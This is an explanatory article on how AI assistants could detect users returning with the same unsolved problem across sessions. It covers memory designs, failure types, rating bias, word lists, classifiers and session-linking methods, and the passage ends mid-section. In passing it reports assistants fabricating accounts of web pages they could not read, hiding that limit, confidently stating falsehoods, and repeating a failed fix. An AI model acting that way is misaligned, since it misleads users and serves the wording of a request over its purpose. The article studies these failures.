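# Detecting repeated failure across sessions in AI assistants

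## What a repeated failure is and what it could show

Detecting repeated failure across sessions means noticing that one person keeps coming back to an AI assistant with the same unsolved problem. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chat programs built on large language models, which produce text in reply to text. Early versions kept nothing from previous conversations, so a fifth request for help with the same broken printer looked like a first. Many assistants now have persistent memory, which is information about a user that they keep from one conversation and can use in later ones. With it, an assistant could recognise the fifth request and try something new or bring in a person.

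The pattern also matters to alignment, the question of whether an AI system pursues what its user needs. When a user keeps returning, the assistant may be satisfying requests without serving the purpose behind them. But the user may equally be returning because their bank is slow or because they are writing a long novel.

### Basic terms

A session is one continuous conversation between a user and an assistant, which ends when the user leaves or opens a new chat. A failure occurs when the assistant does not give the user what they needed, whether or not the user notices or says so. Friction is any event in a conversation that slows progress towards the user's goal, including useful clarification. Frustration is the user's emotional reaction to blocked progress, which may not show in the text. A stuck problem is an unsolved problem that a single user has brought to the assistant in several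 sessions.

Friction and failure often occur together, but each can occur alone. Suppose an accountant asks for a letter to the tax office, and the assistant first asks which year the letter concerns. The question adds friction but improves the letter. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude and found friction in 49.7% of them. Much of it helped. When users responded by challenging the model's reasoning, 81.5% of the conversations ended productively. A detector that treated friction as failure would flag about half of all conversations, including many that were going well.

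An AI assistant can fail without the user giving any overt sign of it. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call these invisible failures, and they made up most of the failures in their sample of ChatGPT conversations. One kind is the confidence trap. For example, a student writing an essay asks for the date of a treaty, gets a wrong year stated confidently, says thank you and hands in the essay.

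Users can also be frustrated when the assistant hasn't failed. A traveller may type in capitals about an airline that lost his luggage and still receive the claim letter he needs. Frustration can also come from obstacles that are there by design. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) studied a writing assistant with deliberate obstacles meant to make people think harder. The obstacles stayed the same for every task, which frustrated some participants who only wanted a quick piece of information.

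The assistant failed the student with the wrong date, but he has no stuck problem because he never comes back. A problem can also be stuck without the assistant having failed. A woman waiting for a visa asks every week whether her papers are in order and gets a correct answer each time, but her problem remains unsolved because the consulate has not decided.

A user may work on several problems in one session or return to the same problem over many sessions. A problem that spans sessions is easy to miss when each conversation is analyzed separately. Shao and colleagues found that users restarted in response to friction in only 0.8% of the conversations that had friction, but they could count only restarts within the same chat. If a user gave up and tried again in a new chat the next morning, the two attempts appeared as unrelated conversations.

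### The example of the double-counted refunds

Suppose the owner of a small shop keeps her books in a spreadsheet. Each week she downloads a file of transactions from her bank and pastes it in. A formula adds up the refunds and subtracts them from her takings. One day she sees that the refund total is too high and asks an AI assistant to fix the formula.

The assistant finds lines that the formula counts twice and rewrites it to leave them out, which corrects the total. The user thanks the assistant. The following week the total is wrong again, and she opens a new chat. She does this four times in three weeks, and each time the assistant repairs the formula and she leaves politely.

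The error comes from the bank's export, not the formula. The export lists every refund twice, once on the day she issues it and once on the day the bank settles it, so a $40 refund takes $80 off her income. Each repair handles only the duplicates in the current file, and the next export contains new ones.

She is polite because the number on the screen is correct at the end of each session. She might well have accepted a wrong one. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites older research on spreadsheets in which people were far more likely to accept a wrong value than to doubt a right one. Just seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it.

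The four sessions reveal an unresolved problem only when they are read in sequence. Each looks like a success on its own, with no complaint about the assistant, no raised voice and hardly any friction.

### What assistants keep between sessions

An assistant could see that sequence only if it has kept enough of it. Current products combine three forms of memory, and each tends to lose information needed for unfinished work.

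Saved facts are short statements about the user, mostly preferences and personal facts. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the system stores statements such as "the user is vegetarian" and inserts them as text at the start of each new conversation. ChatGPT's memory began in this form in April 2024. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's history of the feature, the system wrote these notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues such as an explicit request to remember something. Anything not written down was lost, and the saved notes went out of date. Gemini has a version that users fill in themselves (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*). For the shop owner, a saved fact might read "keeps her accounts in a spreadsheet", which is true and useful but doesn't mention refunds.

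Running summaries cover more material. A background process reads many conversations and condenses them into a description that it keeps up to date. ChatGPT now largely works this way. Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, writes a new summary every 24 hours, while its newer one saves separate topics as the user chats, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. In both products, software rather than the user writes most of what is stored.

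The weakness of a summary is that its writer does not know what anyone will later ask. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) puts this in terms of information theory. Let X be the original conversation, Z the compressed version, and A the answer to some future question. Then

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Compression can leave the information about A intact or reduce it, but it can never add to it. The details at greatest risk are rejected options, negations, exact values and dates, which are what a second attempt at a repair needs. "Helped with a refund formula" may survive in a summary when "excluding these rows did not solve it" does not.

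Summarising conversations can lose a lot of detail. *KV-LTM* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted four facts in each of 50 long conversations. The system reproduced 14.0% of the facts exactly after summarisation, compared with 89.5% when it searched the original text. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) also finds that original passages work better than extracted facts for answering questions about long conversations. The difference may come more from losing the original wording than from summarising itself, since extracted notes that kept literal quotations scored 93.0% in the test *KV-LTM* reports.

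Search over past chats avoids the loss by leaving the old conversations whole, but the user or the assistant has to start the search. Claude's help page tells users to ask for it. ChatGPT looks for earlier context when it seems likely to improve a reply, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that it does not do so for every response. Claude also searches each project, a separate workspace for related chats, only from within that project. If the shop owner asked twice inside a project called "Accounts" and twice outside it, no single search would find all four sessions.

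Even if the search finds them, the assistant must still work out how matters stand now. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* that this is a separate difficulty. They gave a model 306 questions about long chat histories, along with every fact it needed, and it failed on 36. In 16 of those failures, two judging models agreed that it had the current fact in view but acted on an outdated or incomplete version. Human annotators assigned fewer failures to this category, so 16 is an upper bound. On a harder test, designed to draw out outdated answers, the same model gave the current answer only 15% of the time with the whole history in view. The best existing memory system reached 20% with that model, and a method that marks old entries as replaced reached 36%. The shop owner's history could lead to the same mistake, because it contains four statements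 that the formula now works.

An issue record would fill the gap by storing, for a single problem, what was tried, when, and with what result. The result is the hardest part to obtain. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that records finishing a task and the user hearing the answer as two separate events. For a stuck problem, it also matters whether the answer kept working after the user left. In *Dreaming*, OpenAI lists three aims for good memory: carrying context forward, following preferences and staying current. The list does not include finding out whether earlier advice worked.

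### Why problems come back

Poor memory is only one reason for a return. The others differ a good deal in what they show about the assistant.

A failure may repeat because the assistant is unable to do the job. O'Brien and colleagues give the most direct evidence of people returning for this reason. They studied programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a version of ChatGPT that could not open web pages, using scrambled internet addresses as a rough stand-in for individual users. People asked it to read a web page from 144 addresses, of which 26 (18%) appeared in more than one such conversation. Those 26 accounted for nearly half of all such conversations. In contrast, the 62 conversations requesting images came from 62 different addresses. The assistant had openly said that it could not do something in 62.9% of the image conversations but in only 25.3% of those about web pages. Users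 may have kept asking about web pages because an invented account of a page looks like an answer, while a missing picture is obvious. It is also possible that users whose requests visibly failed left for good, and the data cannot separate these two explanations.

An assistant's limited ability is not in itself an alignment failure, but concealing that limit is closer to one, since the user then comes back because the assistant misled them.

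Misread intent bears most directly on alignment. The shop owner asks for a working formula, but she needs her books to agree with her bank account. Potts and Sudhof use "silent mismatch" to mean a plausible response to a goal the user did not have. The user and the assistant often share the fault. In 42.0% of the conversations with friction that Shao and colleagues examined, a vague request and a wrong interpretation compounded each other. A single misreading is an ordinary mistake, but an assistant that keeps the same reading after three failed repairs, when it has the means to know they failed, is pursuing the wording of the request at the expense of its purpose.

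Users may also return with the same problem because the assistant lost the context of earlier sessions. It might have solved the problem with that context, but not always. In *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three memory systems raised the average progress score on multi-step tasks from 0.238 to 0.316, yet few attempts reached the end of a task. An assistant may also retrieve the right information without connecting it. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) describes cases in which a system retrieved the correct procedure and several relevant facts about the user but missed how the facts changed the procedure. If the product never stored the earlier sessions, the failure comes from the product's design and is little evidence of what the model is trying to do.

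An assistant should look for the cause of a repeated failure even when it can't fix that cause itself. It cannot change the bank's export or make a consulate work faster. With the export, however, it could ask to see the raw file, notice the paired lines and tell the shop owner to remove duplicates before pasting.

A justified refusal can bring a user back too. If someone asks four times for help reading a partner's private messages and the assistant refuses each time, the demand is unmet but the assistant has behaved properly. Shao and colleagues describe users who responded to refusals with urgency, emotional appeals or claims of authority. A system that treated every return as a problem to fix would pressure the assistant to give in. But some refusals are mistaken. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed users of seven assistants and found that content filtering and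 invented facts were the most common frustrations. A mistaken refusal is a failure, and it bears on alignment if the assistant weighed the user's interests wrongly.

Finally, a user may return to a topic because they want to keep working on it. A novelist may revise the same chapter twenty times, and a learner may practise the same verb forms every evening, with a different request each time. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into checks that a computer can run, has a useful rule for identifying repetition within one conversation. Rephrasing a request counts as repetition, and so does reporting that the last suggestion did not work. Adding a requirement, or information that changes what the user needs, does not count. The rule would treat the shop owner's requests as repetitions, but not the novelist's.

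### Alignment signal or quality measure

The argument for treating recurrence as an alignment signal is that users rate a session before they can tell whether the help worked. When a session ends, the shop owner can judge whether the assistant was pleasant and whether the total looks right, but not whether next week's books will balance, which is what she came for. She would rate all four sessions as successes, and a company that trained its model on those ratings would reward patching the formula. Her return shows how the repair turned out. Coming back also takes her time, so it is harder to dismiss as a passing mood than a click on a thumbs-down button, and nobody has to ask her to do it.

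This argument is strongest where an assistant can look successful without being useful. The web-page requests in O'Brien and colleagues' study are an example, if the invented answers were what brought people back. A convincing fabrication scores as well as a true answer on a measure that stops at the end of the session.

Support desks, however, have long dealt with the same pattern and treat it as a service problem. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support system for users of high-performance computers, reports that 18% of the tickets marked complete had not actually been resolved. This can be explained without a theory of the support staff's aims. More capable models also avoid many failures without any evident change in aims. When Potts and Sudhof gave 2,000 old single-message requests to newer models, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%.

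The count is also ambiguous, because it rises when a novelist keeps returning to work they enjoy and falls when an unhappy user gives up. In Awan and colleagues' survey, 82.4% of active users had two or more assistants, so someone who stops returning may have solved the problem or may have taken it to a competitor. The respondents came largely from technology forums and probably switch more readily than most people, but a low recurrence rate could still result from dissatisfied users leaving.

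The objections are right about the recurrence rate alone, which is a noisy measure of quality because it mixes causes that call for opposite responses. A single history can support a stronger conclusion if it also shows what information the assistant had. In the shop owner's first session, patching the formula was a reasonable guess. If the assistant offers the same patch in the fourth session with access to the first three, it is disregarding evidence that the patch does not meet her needs. If it never had access to the earlier sessions, the model's conduct in the fourth is no worse than in the first. The product as a whole has still failed her four times, and whether that counts as misalignment depends on whether the term covers only the model or also the memory and the company's choices around it.

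## Recognising failure within one conversation

An assistant can learn from three failed repairs only if something marked them as failures. The easiest evidence to collect comes from the user, who may click a rating, swear, correct the assistant or leave. Developers can also run classifiers or language models on the conversation, which takes more computation. Much of this evidence concerns how the user felt or how the conversation reads rather than whether the help worked.

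### Ratings

A thumbs-up or a star rating comes directly from the user, but most users never give one. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) studied 15,000 users of OpenHands, a programming agent that asked for a rating out of five stars whenever it finished a task. Users rated only about 5% of interactions, and only 12.75% of users rated more than one session. Ratings therefore rarely cover the series of sessions that would reveal a repeated failure.

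Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 800 of 1,000 conversations go well, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating but 10% of dissatisfied ones do. The company receives 8 thumbs up and 20 thumbs down, which suggests a success rate of 29% when the true rate is 80%. If Y = 1 marks a good conversation and R = 1 a rated one, the average rating estimates P(Y = 1 | R = 1), while the company wants to know P(Y = 1).

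Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system with a gap of about this size, where satisfaction was 34% in the raw ratings and 83% after correction. Their method groups conversations by topic and estimates how likely satisfied and dissatisfied users are to respond. On simulated feedback, it came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true figure, while the raw average was off by 25 to 43. The method needed rough response rates in advance, and without them its error was 22 to 33 points. Even a perfect correction would fix only the average and could not identify which unrated sessions failed. The bias may also run the other way, as OpenHands ratings averaged 4.07 out of 5, which doesn't suggest that mostly dissatisfied users responded.

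A good rating also doesn't show that the user's problem was solved. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers, where an automatic check could establish whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 57.5% of the conversations the raters found satisfying and in 57.3% of the whole sample, so a good rating did not help predict the result. Real customers might have noticed more than these outside raters. But in a separate set of maths tutoring conversations, 38.7% of those that people rated at least 8 out of 10 had an incorrect result.

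### Word lists

A word list flags any message that contains certain words or phrases. It takes almost no compute to run on every message, so it also covers users who never give ratings.

Anthropic uses one in Claude Code, its programming assistant. This became public on 31 March 2026, when the company accidentally released the tool's source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) traces the leak to an internal debugging file included in a routine update, and Kim's *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026) explains that this file contained the full readable source. According to a PCWorld article reproduced on longform.social, a component named userPromptKeywords.ts checks each message for text such as "wtf", "horrible", "awful" and "this sucks".

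When a message matches, the program records it as negative. Tangermann reports in *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language* that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic uses the signal. Cherny described it as one of several ways to tell whether people are having a good experience, and said the company plots it on a dashboard. Kim told Scientific American, in *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, that the flag does not change the model's replies and only shows whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Tangermann also quotes a developer who found a fuller mood classifier for Anthropic's own employees, which asks them to share the transcript when they are frustrated.

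The leak did not include the code of Claude's desktop and web apps, so it is unclear whether they have a similar list. The public accounts do not establish how long Anthropic keeps the flags, how often they are right, or whether it connects them to a user's other sessions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Scientific American that a signal collected for one purpose can spread to other parts of a product without users expecting it. A flag made for a dashboard could end up in a user's record this way.

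The list works better for a dashboard than it would for such a record. If it misses the same share of frustrated users in every release, a rise in the count is still evidence of more frustration. A single flag is much weaker evidence, since a programmer who asks for help with "this horrible function" is complaining about the code. The list also misses calm reports of failure. A copy of the pattern in a reader's comment on Slashdot (2026) has no entry that would match a sentence like "it still doesn't work". *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) cites earlier work in which keyword rules detected only a small fraction of users' frustration.

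A longer list would catch more failures but also raise more false alarms. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats "don't", "no" and "not" as frequent signs of dissatisfaction with the previous reply, and thanks as a sign of satisfaction. But "do not change the header" is an ordinary instruction, and the shop owner with the double-counted refunds said thank you for a repair that failed after a week.

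### Follow-up messages

A user's next message often shows what was wrong with the last reply. Researchers call this implicit feedback, because the user is trying to get something done and has not been asked for an opinion. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, use five categories from earlier work: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, asking for missing information, and praising the reply. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

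Software finds these messages less reliably than people do. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found 35.9% of the messages that the human annotators had marked as feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged were ones they had marked. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can find feedback in a conversation that ends after one reply.

Follow-ups can also be ambiguous. Liu and colleagues count "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, although the user may only have thought of the labels on seeing it. Some corrections are a useful part of reaching a good result. Praise can mislead too, since users in these datasets often praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused.

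In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), a model judged that 47.9% of real feedback would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The rest was personal, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. The researchers discarded the personal cases because they wanted to improve a model for everybody. Those cases are among the most useful for a record about one user's problem, because they describe what that user needs.

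The same researchers tested how much the content of feedback helps by asking models to improve a faulty reply with and without it. On real conversations, the larger model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it, and the smaller model went from 26% to 53%. Another model judged whether the problem was fixed, but its judgments matched those of human annotators only weakly on these cases. They matched well in a second test with deliberately planted errors and simulated feedback, where the larger model improved from 86.3% to 95.6% and the smaller from 42.7% to 77.9%. An assistant that stores only "user dissatisfied" loses the content that helped. Other researchers have used follow-ups to train models, with mixed results, but the user's words are useful even without training.

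### Abandonment

Many users who don't get what they need simply leave. Software can easily record when a user leaves, but people also leave when they have what they came for. Potts and Sudhof use "walkaway" for a conversation that ends with the user's goal unresolved and no complaint. Walkaways were the most common type of failure in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and were also hard to recognise. Two language models judged which of the same transcripts contained a walkaway and agreed 49% of the time, little more than chance.

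Other evidence can help explain why a user left. Chen and colleagues compared OpenHands running on two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and found that sessions with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages. They concluded that people were giving up rather than finishing sooner, because GPT-5's users also gave lower ratings and sent 16% fewer code changes to their shared repositories. A general assistant seldom has anything like a repository to check, so it usually can't tell whether the user posted the letter or cooked the meal it helped with.

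### Classifiers tested on users' own labels

Most studies of dissatisfaction rely on outsiders who read a conversation and guess how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from the users themselves. Its English data consist of 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The task was to detect from a user's message whether the previous reply had dissatisfied them. Of the 824 messages, 147 (17.8%) followed such a reply.

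The researchers measured success by the area under the precision-recall curve. A detector gives each message a score and flags those above some threshold. Precision is the share of flagged messages that really followed a dissatisfying reply. Recall is the share of all such messages that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Plotting precision P against recall r for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is

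AUPRC = ∫₀¹ P(r) dr,

which is the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%. One that guesses at random scores about 17.8%, since that share of its flags will be right wherever the threshold lies.

The best methods scored about 33%, so on average roughly one flag in three was correct. A small classifier trained on the data scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1, a much larger model that was given instructions but not trained on the data, scored about 26% when it saw only the user's message and about 20% when it also saw the assistant's reply. It sometimes mistook an ordinary change of subject for dissatisfaction.

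Another group of methods treats dissatisfied messages as anomalies, turning text into a list of numbers and looking for messages that lie far from the others. The best of them scored 20.0% on the user's message alone and 32.8% when it also had the user's previous message. Saito and colleagues suggest two reasons for the improvement. First, the dissatisfied messages that benefited were short, averaging 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that were easy to detect in any case. One user asked for an Instagram profile text for a watch shop and then wrote only "SHORTER", which means little without the earlier request. Second, the style of these messages differed more from the user's previous message, which can be a clue even when the words are neutral.

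The anomaly method looks for change between messages, so it has trouble when users repeat themselves. One user wrote "10 more", was dissatisfied with the reply, and then wrote "5 more". The method missed the dissatisfaction because the two messages were so similar, although a trained classifier caught it. This gap matters because people whose problem remains unsolved may well repeat themselves. Adding the previous message also gave no advantage in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, although those datasets had only 6 to 26 conversations each.

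Even the English result is tentative. The small classifier scored 32.0% when it saw only the assistant's reply, so it may have learned more about which replies tend to annoy people than about how annoyed people write. Messages from the same conversation could also appear in both the training and test data. And the labels record dissatisfaction, which the student would not have reported because he accepted the wrong date for his treaty.

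### Language models that read the transcript

A language model can read a whole conversation and judge whether the user got what they needed. This method costs more than the others but can find invisible failures. Potts and Sudhof used it on 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

In the first of two stages, three models tagged specific events in each conversation, such as the user repeating a request or the assistant contradicting itself. There were 50 tags for the assistant's behaviour and 13 for the user's. In the second stage, a model received only a short report of these tags, including where the three models had disagreed, and decided whether the conversation contained a failure and, if so, what kind.

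To test the method, Potts and Sudhof had two models label the same 10,000 conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is how often the two agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the models read the raw conversations, they agreed on 86% of failure labels, with a kappa of 0.62. Working from the tag reports, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.84. Giving them both the report and the conversation produced a kappa of 0.77.

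Part of this improvement comes from giving both models the same digest, which leaves them less to disagree about. Agreement on the tags was lower, with a kappa of 0.60 for the user expressing frustration, 0.49 for factual errors and 0.20 for silent assumptions by the assistant. All these figures measure agreement between models, and no users confirmed that the conversations had failed.

The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations. Of these failures, 12% were visible, meaning the user reacted to the problem, and 79% were invisible. The other 9% were mixed, because the user noticed one problem and missed another. Potts and Sudhof sorted the invisible and mixed failures into eight types, and a conversation could belong to several.

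| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Walkaway | The user leaves without a solution and without complaining. |
| Silent mismatch | The assistant pursues a goal the user did not have, and neither side notices. |
| Confidence trap | The assistant states something false with certainty, and the user accepts it. |
| Drift | The conversation moves away from what the user wanted. |
| Death spiral | The user keeps asking or correcting, and the assistant keeps giving much the same answer. |
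| Contradiction unravel | The assistant reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it. |
| Partial recovery | The user or the assistant spots a problem, but the correction is incomplete. |
| Mystery failure | The user's goal goes unmet and no other type explains why. |

The death spiral is the closest of these to a stuck problem, because the user makes repeated attempts within one session. The shop owner's sessions would probably count as successes, although a model might flag a possible recurring problem if she opened by mentioning that the total was wrong again.

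The 79% figure depends partly on the length of the conversations. Nearly two thirds of them contained only one user message, so the user had no later message in which to object. In conversations with several user messages, 50% of failures were invisible. This is a better estimate of how often users don't react to a failure when they write again.

Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the single-message requests to four newer models, which failed far less often. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user was there to respond to the new replies. The test also did not cover the consumer products built around the models or any change in what people ask for. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also assigned the final labels, so the labeller no longer had the large advantage in ability that it had over the 2023 models.

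Whether a failure is visible also depends on the user. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, labelled about 21,000 conversations for the user's skill with AI. Among the most skilled users, 59% of failures were visible, compared with 12% among the least skilled. This comparison is partly circular, because the model that judged skill counted refining and questioning the assistant's answers as skilled behaviour. Even so, a system that relies on complaints will mostly detect failures reported by users who readily question the assistant's answers, and the users it misses may need the most help.

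A model that reads transcripts is also limited by what they contain. Bodhwani and colleagues gave some judging models the customer's goal and a log of the agent's actions, and asked them whether the agent had resolved the task. Other models saw only the conversation and rated how it felt. In a large set of conversations, 40.2% had failed. The failure rate was 20.0% among conversations the better-informed judges accepted and 32.7% among those the other judges accepted. This advantage was not dependable, since in a comparison with the human raters, between 47.6% and 59.5% of the conversations that each group or judge found satisfying had failed.

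Models also tend to overlook faults they could not have fixed themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected real cases where the larger model had solved the user's problem only with feedback, and asked a strong judging model to choose between the fixed and unfixed replies. It preferred the fixed one 34% of the time. In a controlled test, the larger model judged other replies correctly in 87.7% of cases where it could fix the error without feedback, and 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. An assistant that reviews its own sessions is therefore likely to miss some of the failures for which it most needs an outside view.

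Such judgments also don't closely match what users report. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* reports that the people who checked a model's satisfaction scores by hand agreed with over 87% of them, but they weren't the users either. Chen and colleagues compared three models' judgments with ratings from OpenHands users and found correlations between 0.14 and 0.23, where 1 would be a perfect match. A simpler statistical model trained on features such as the user's tone and whether they kept the code reached 0.29.

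### Frustration in the voice

Tone of voice can show that a user is frustrated, but a transcript doesn't record it. Someone can say "can you check the total" pleasantly or irritably, and the transcript will be the same. Some voice assistants convert speech to text before it reaches the language model, while newer ones process the sound directly and could in principle detect the difference.

Luo and colleagues tested eight models of the newer kind. They recorded 353 tasks in synthetic speech, each in four versions that combined neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or mildly frustrated voice. When asked to label the tone of voice, the models labelled at most 3.1% of clips as frustrated when the voice was frustrated but the wording was neutral. When the wording was frustrated but the voice was neutral, they labelled 40% to 75% of clips as frustrated, despite instructions to ignore the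 words. Seven of the eight detected strong acted anger in most recordings, so the difficulty was with milder emotion.

In two models whose internals the researchers could examine, information about the tone was present early in processing but faded before the answer, so better training might recover it. Human listeners did better than the models, but they classified the voice correctly in only 65.3% of judgments, where guessing would give 50%, and heard frustration in a quarter of the neutral clips. The clips were synthetic English speech, and real frustrated people may sound different, so these rates may not apply to actual calls. For now, a calm transcript of a spoken session is poor evidence that the user was calm.

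### The value of a single-session flag

A weak detector can become more useful when a problem spans several sessions. Suppose a detector catches 36% of failed sessions, about the rate at which Liu and colleagues' model found feedback messages. If detections were independent across sessions, it would flag at least one of four failed sessions with probability 1 − 0.64⁴, or about 83%. False alarms also accumulate. Under the same assumption, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of successful sessions would flag at least one of four successful sessions with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

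A detector's errors are unlikely to be independent across sessions, because the same person tends to behave the same way each time. Adding more sessions does not remove errors caused by that consistency. The shop owner is polite every week, so a detector that misses her frustration once will probably miss it four times. A user who swears habitually will trigger a word list whether or not the assistant is helping.

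A flag is therefore best stored with the evidence behind it. A note such as "The user said these rows are still in the total" can guide the next attempt in a way that a mark for negative mood can't. A specific correction should carry more weight than a swear word, and a check of the result should carry more than either. If there is no flag and no check, the record should list the result as unknown. For the shop owner's first session, a useful entry would be "excluded duplicate lines from the formula; total correct when she left; not tested on next week's export".

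## Linking conversations and deciding that a problem recurs

Flags from several sessions suggest that a user is stuck only if the sessions concern the same problem. Three flags in a month could all come from one broken spreadsheet, or from unrelated tasks such as a tax form, a recipe and a letter to a landlord. To distinguish these cases, an assistant has to extract the user's goal from each session, match it to earlier goals, update an issue record, and mark the problem as solved, open or unknown. It can then estimate how likely the user is to be stuck.

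### Extracting and matching goals

The assistant has to describe each goal at a useful level of detail. For the shop owner with the double-counted refunds, "fix the formula in cell F12" is too narrow, because next week she may ask about another cell. "Help with accounts" is too broad, because it would also cover a question about payroll. "Make the refund total agree with the bank" fits all four of her sessions.

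A simple way to match goals is to score how similar a new request is to earlier ones and link them if the score passes a threshold. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) uses this to sort more than 14 million search requests into sessions. Software compares each new request with the latest request in every active session from the same IP address. The new request joins the best-scoring session if the score is at least 0.5, and otherwise starts a new one. A gap of more than ten minutes also starts a new session, so this version would never connect requests that arrive a week apart.

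Research on web search has dealt with longer gaps, because people often spread one search task over several days. Kotov, Bennett and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling and Analysis of Cross-Session Search Tasks*, took a week of searches on Bing and grouped each user's queries by shared words. They first added the words of related queries, so that different wordings had some chance of matching, and then calculated

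J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of words two queries have in common divided by the number of different words in both together. Queries that scored above 0.5 went into the same task.

Human annotators then corrected one task for each of 1,250 users. They removed 232 of the 7,038 queries that the software had put into those tasks and added more than 7,500 that it had missed. About 97% of its matches were right, but it had found fewer than half of the queries that belonged. For example, the software wrongly put a search for a map of South Carolina into a task about visiting Haiti, which contained a search for a map of Haiti. It also failed to connect "pb&j" with "peanut butter recipes".

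A current language model would know what "pb&j" means, but it could still miss a connection that depends on the user's own circumstances. If the shop owner writes "the refund total is too high" one week and "my profit looks too low" the next, the wording doesn't show that the complaints have the same cause. The model could just as easily merge her spreadsheet problem with "A customer wants his refund twice", which shares several words with it but is unrelated.

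Intermediate requests can link two requests that seem unrelated. Wang, Song and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Extract Cross-Session Search Tasks*, describe a user who searched for "sas" and "sas shoes" one day and for "6pm.com" and "coupon for 6pm" the next. On its own, "sas" could mean a shoe brand, a software package or a British army unit, but the search for "sas shoes" shows that the user meant the brand. 6pm.com is a discount shop, so all four queries belong to one shopping task, even though "sas" and "coupon for 6pm" have no words in common.

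Their method therefore links each query to the single earlier query with which it has the strongest connection:

j* = argmax w · φ(qᵢ, qⱼ), for 0 ≤ j < i.

Here φ(qᵢ, qⱼ) is a list of similarity measures for queries i and j, and w contains the weight of each measure, learned from tasks that people grouped by hand. The value j = 0 stands for an empty starting point, so a query that connects to it begins a new task.

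The researchers compared this with a method that joins every pair of queries judged similar and with one that adds a query to a group only if it resembles the whole group. They tested all three on data from Bing users whose tasks annotators had already grouped. The overall score measures how well each method's groups match the annotators', and 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule for joining queries | Joined pairs that were right | Related pairs found | Overall score |
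|---|---|---|---|
| Join every similar pair | 87% | 98% | 0.48 |
| Require similarity to the whole group | 87% | 46% | 0.29 |
| Join only the strongest earlier link | 93% | 93% | 0.59 |

Linking every similar pair of sessions finds nearly all the true connections but makes groups that are too large, because one wrong link merges two unrelated groups. If two problems have five sessions each, a single wrong link creates 25 wrong pairs. *Extracting Hierarchies of Search Tasks & Subtasks via a Bayesian Nonparametric Approach* (2017) describes the same effect in search queries, where long chains of links mix queries from many tasks. An assistant should store the reason for each link so it can undo the link later.

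People also disagree about where one task ends and another begins. The annotators' agreement on which queries belonged together, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.68 and 0.77, so no method could agree perfectly with all the annotators.

A correctly linked series of conversations is not evidence of failure, because people return to tasks for other reasons. In the annotated logs, 57% of tasks with more than one query continued across sessions. *Search, Interrupted* (Agichtein, White and colleagues, 2012) notes that planning a trip or looking for a job can take weeks, and that other parts of life interrupt the search. To identify repeated failure, the assistant needs to know the outcome of each attempt.

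### Separating lasting facts from tasks

An assistant should store a user's unfinished problems separately from permanent facts about the user. The voice assistant Jarvis, which Wang, Cai and colleagues presented in October 2026, keeps two stores for each user across sessions. One contains personal facts and preferences, each with a period of validity and a link to any entry it replaces. The other contains past tasks with their versions, results and files.

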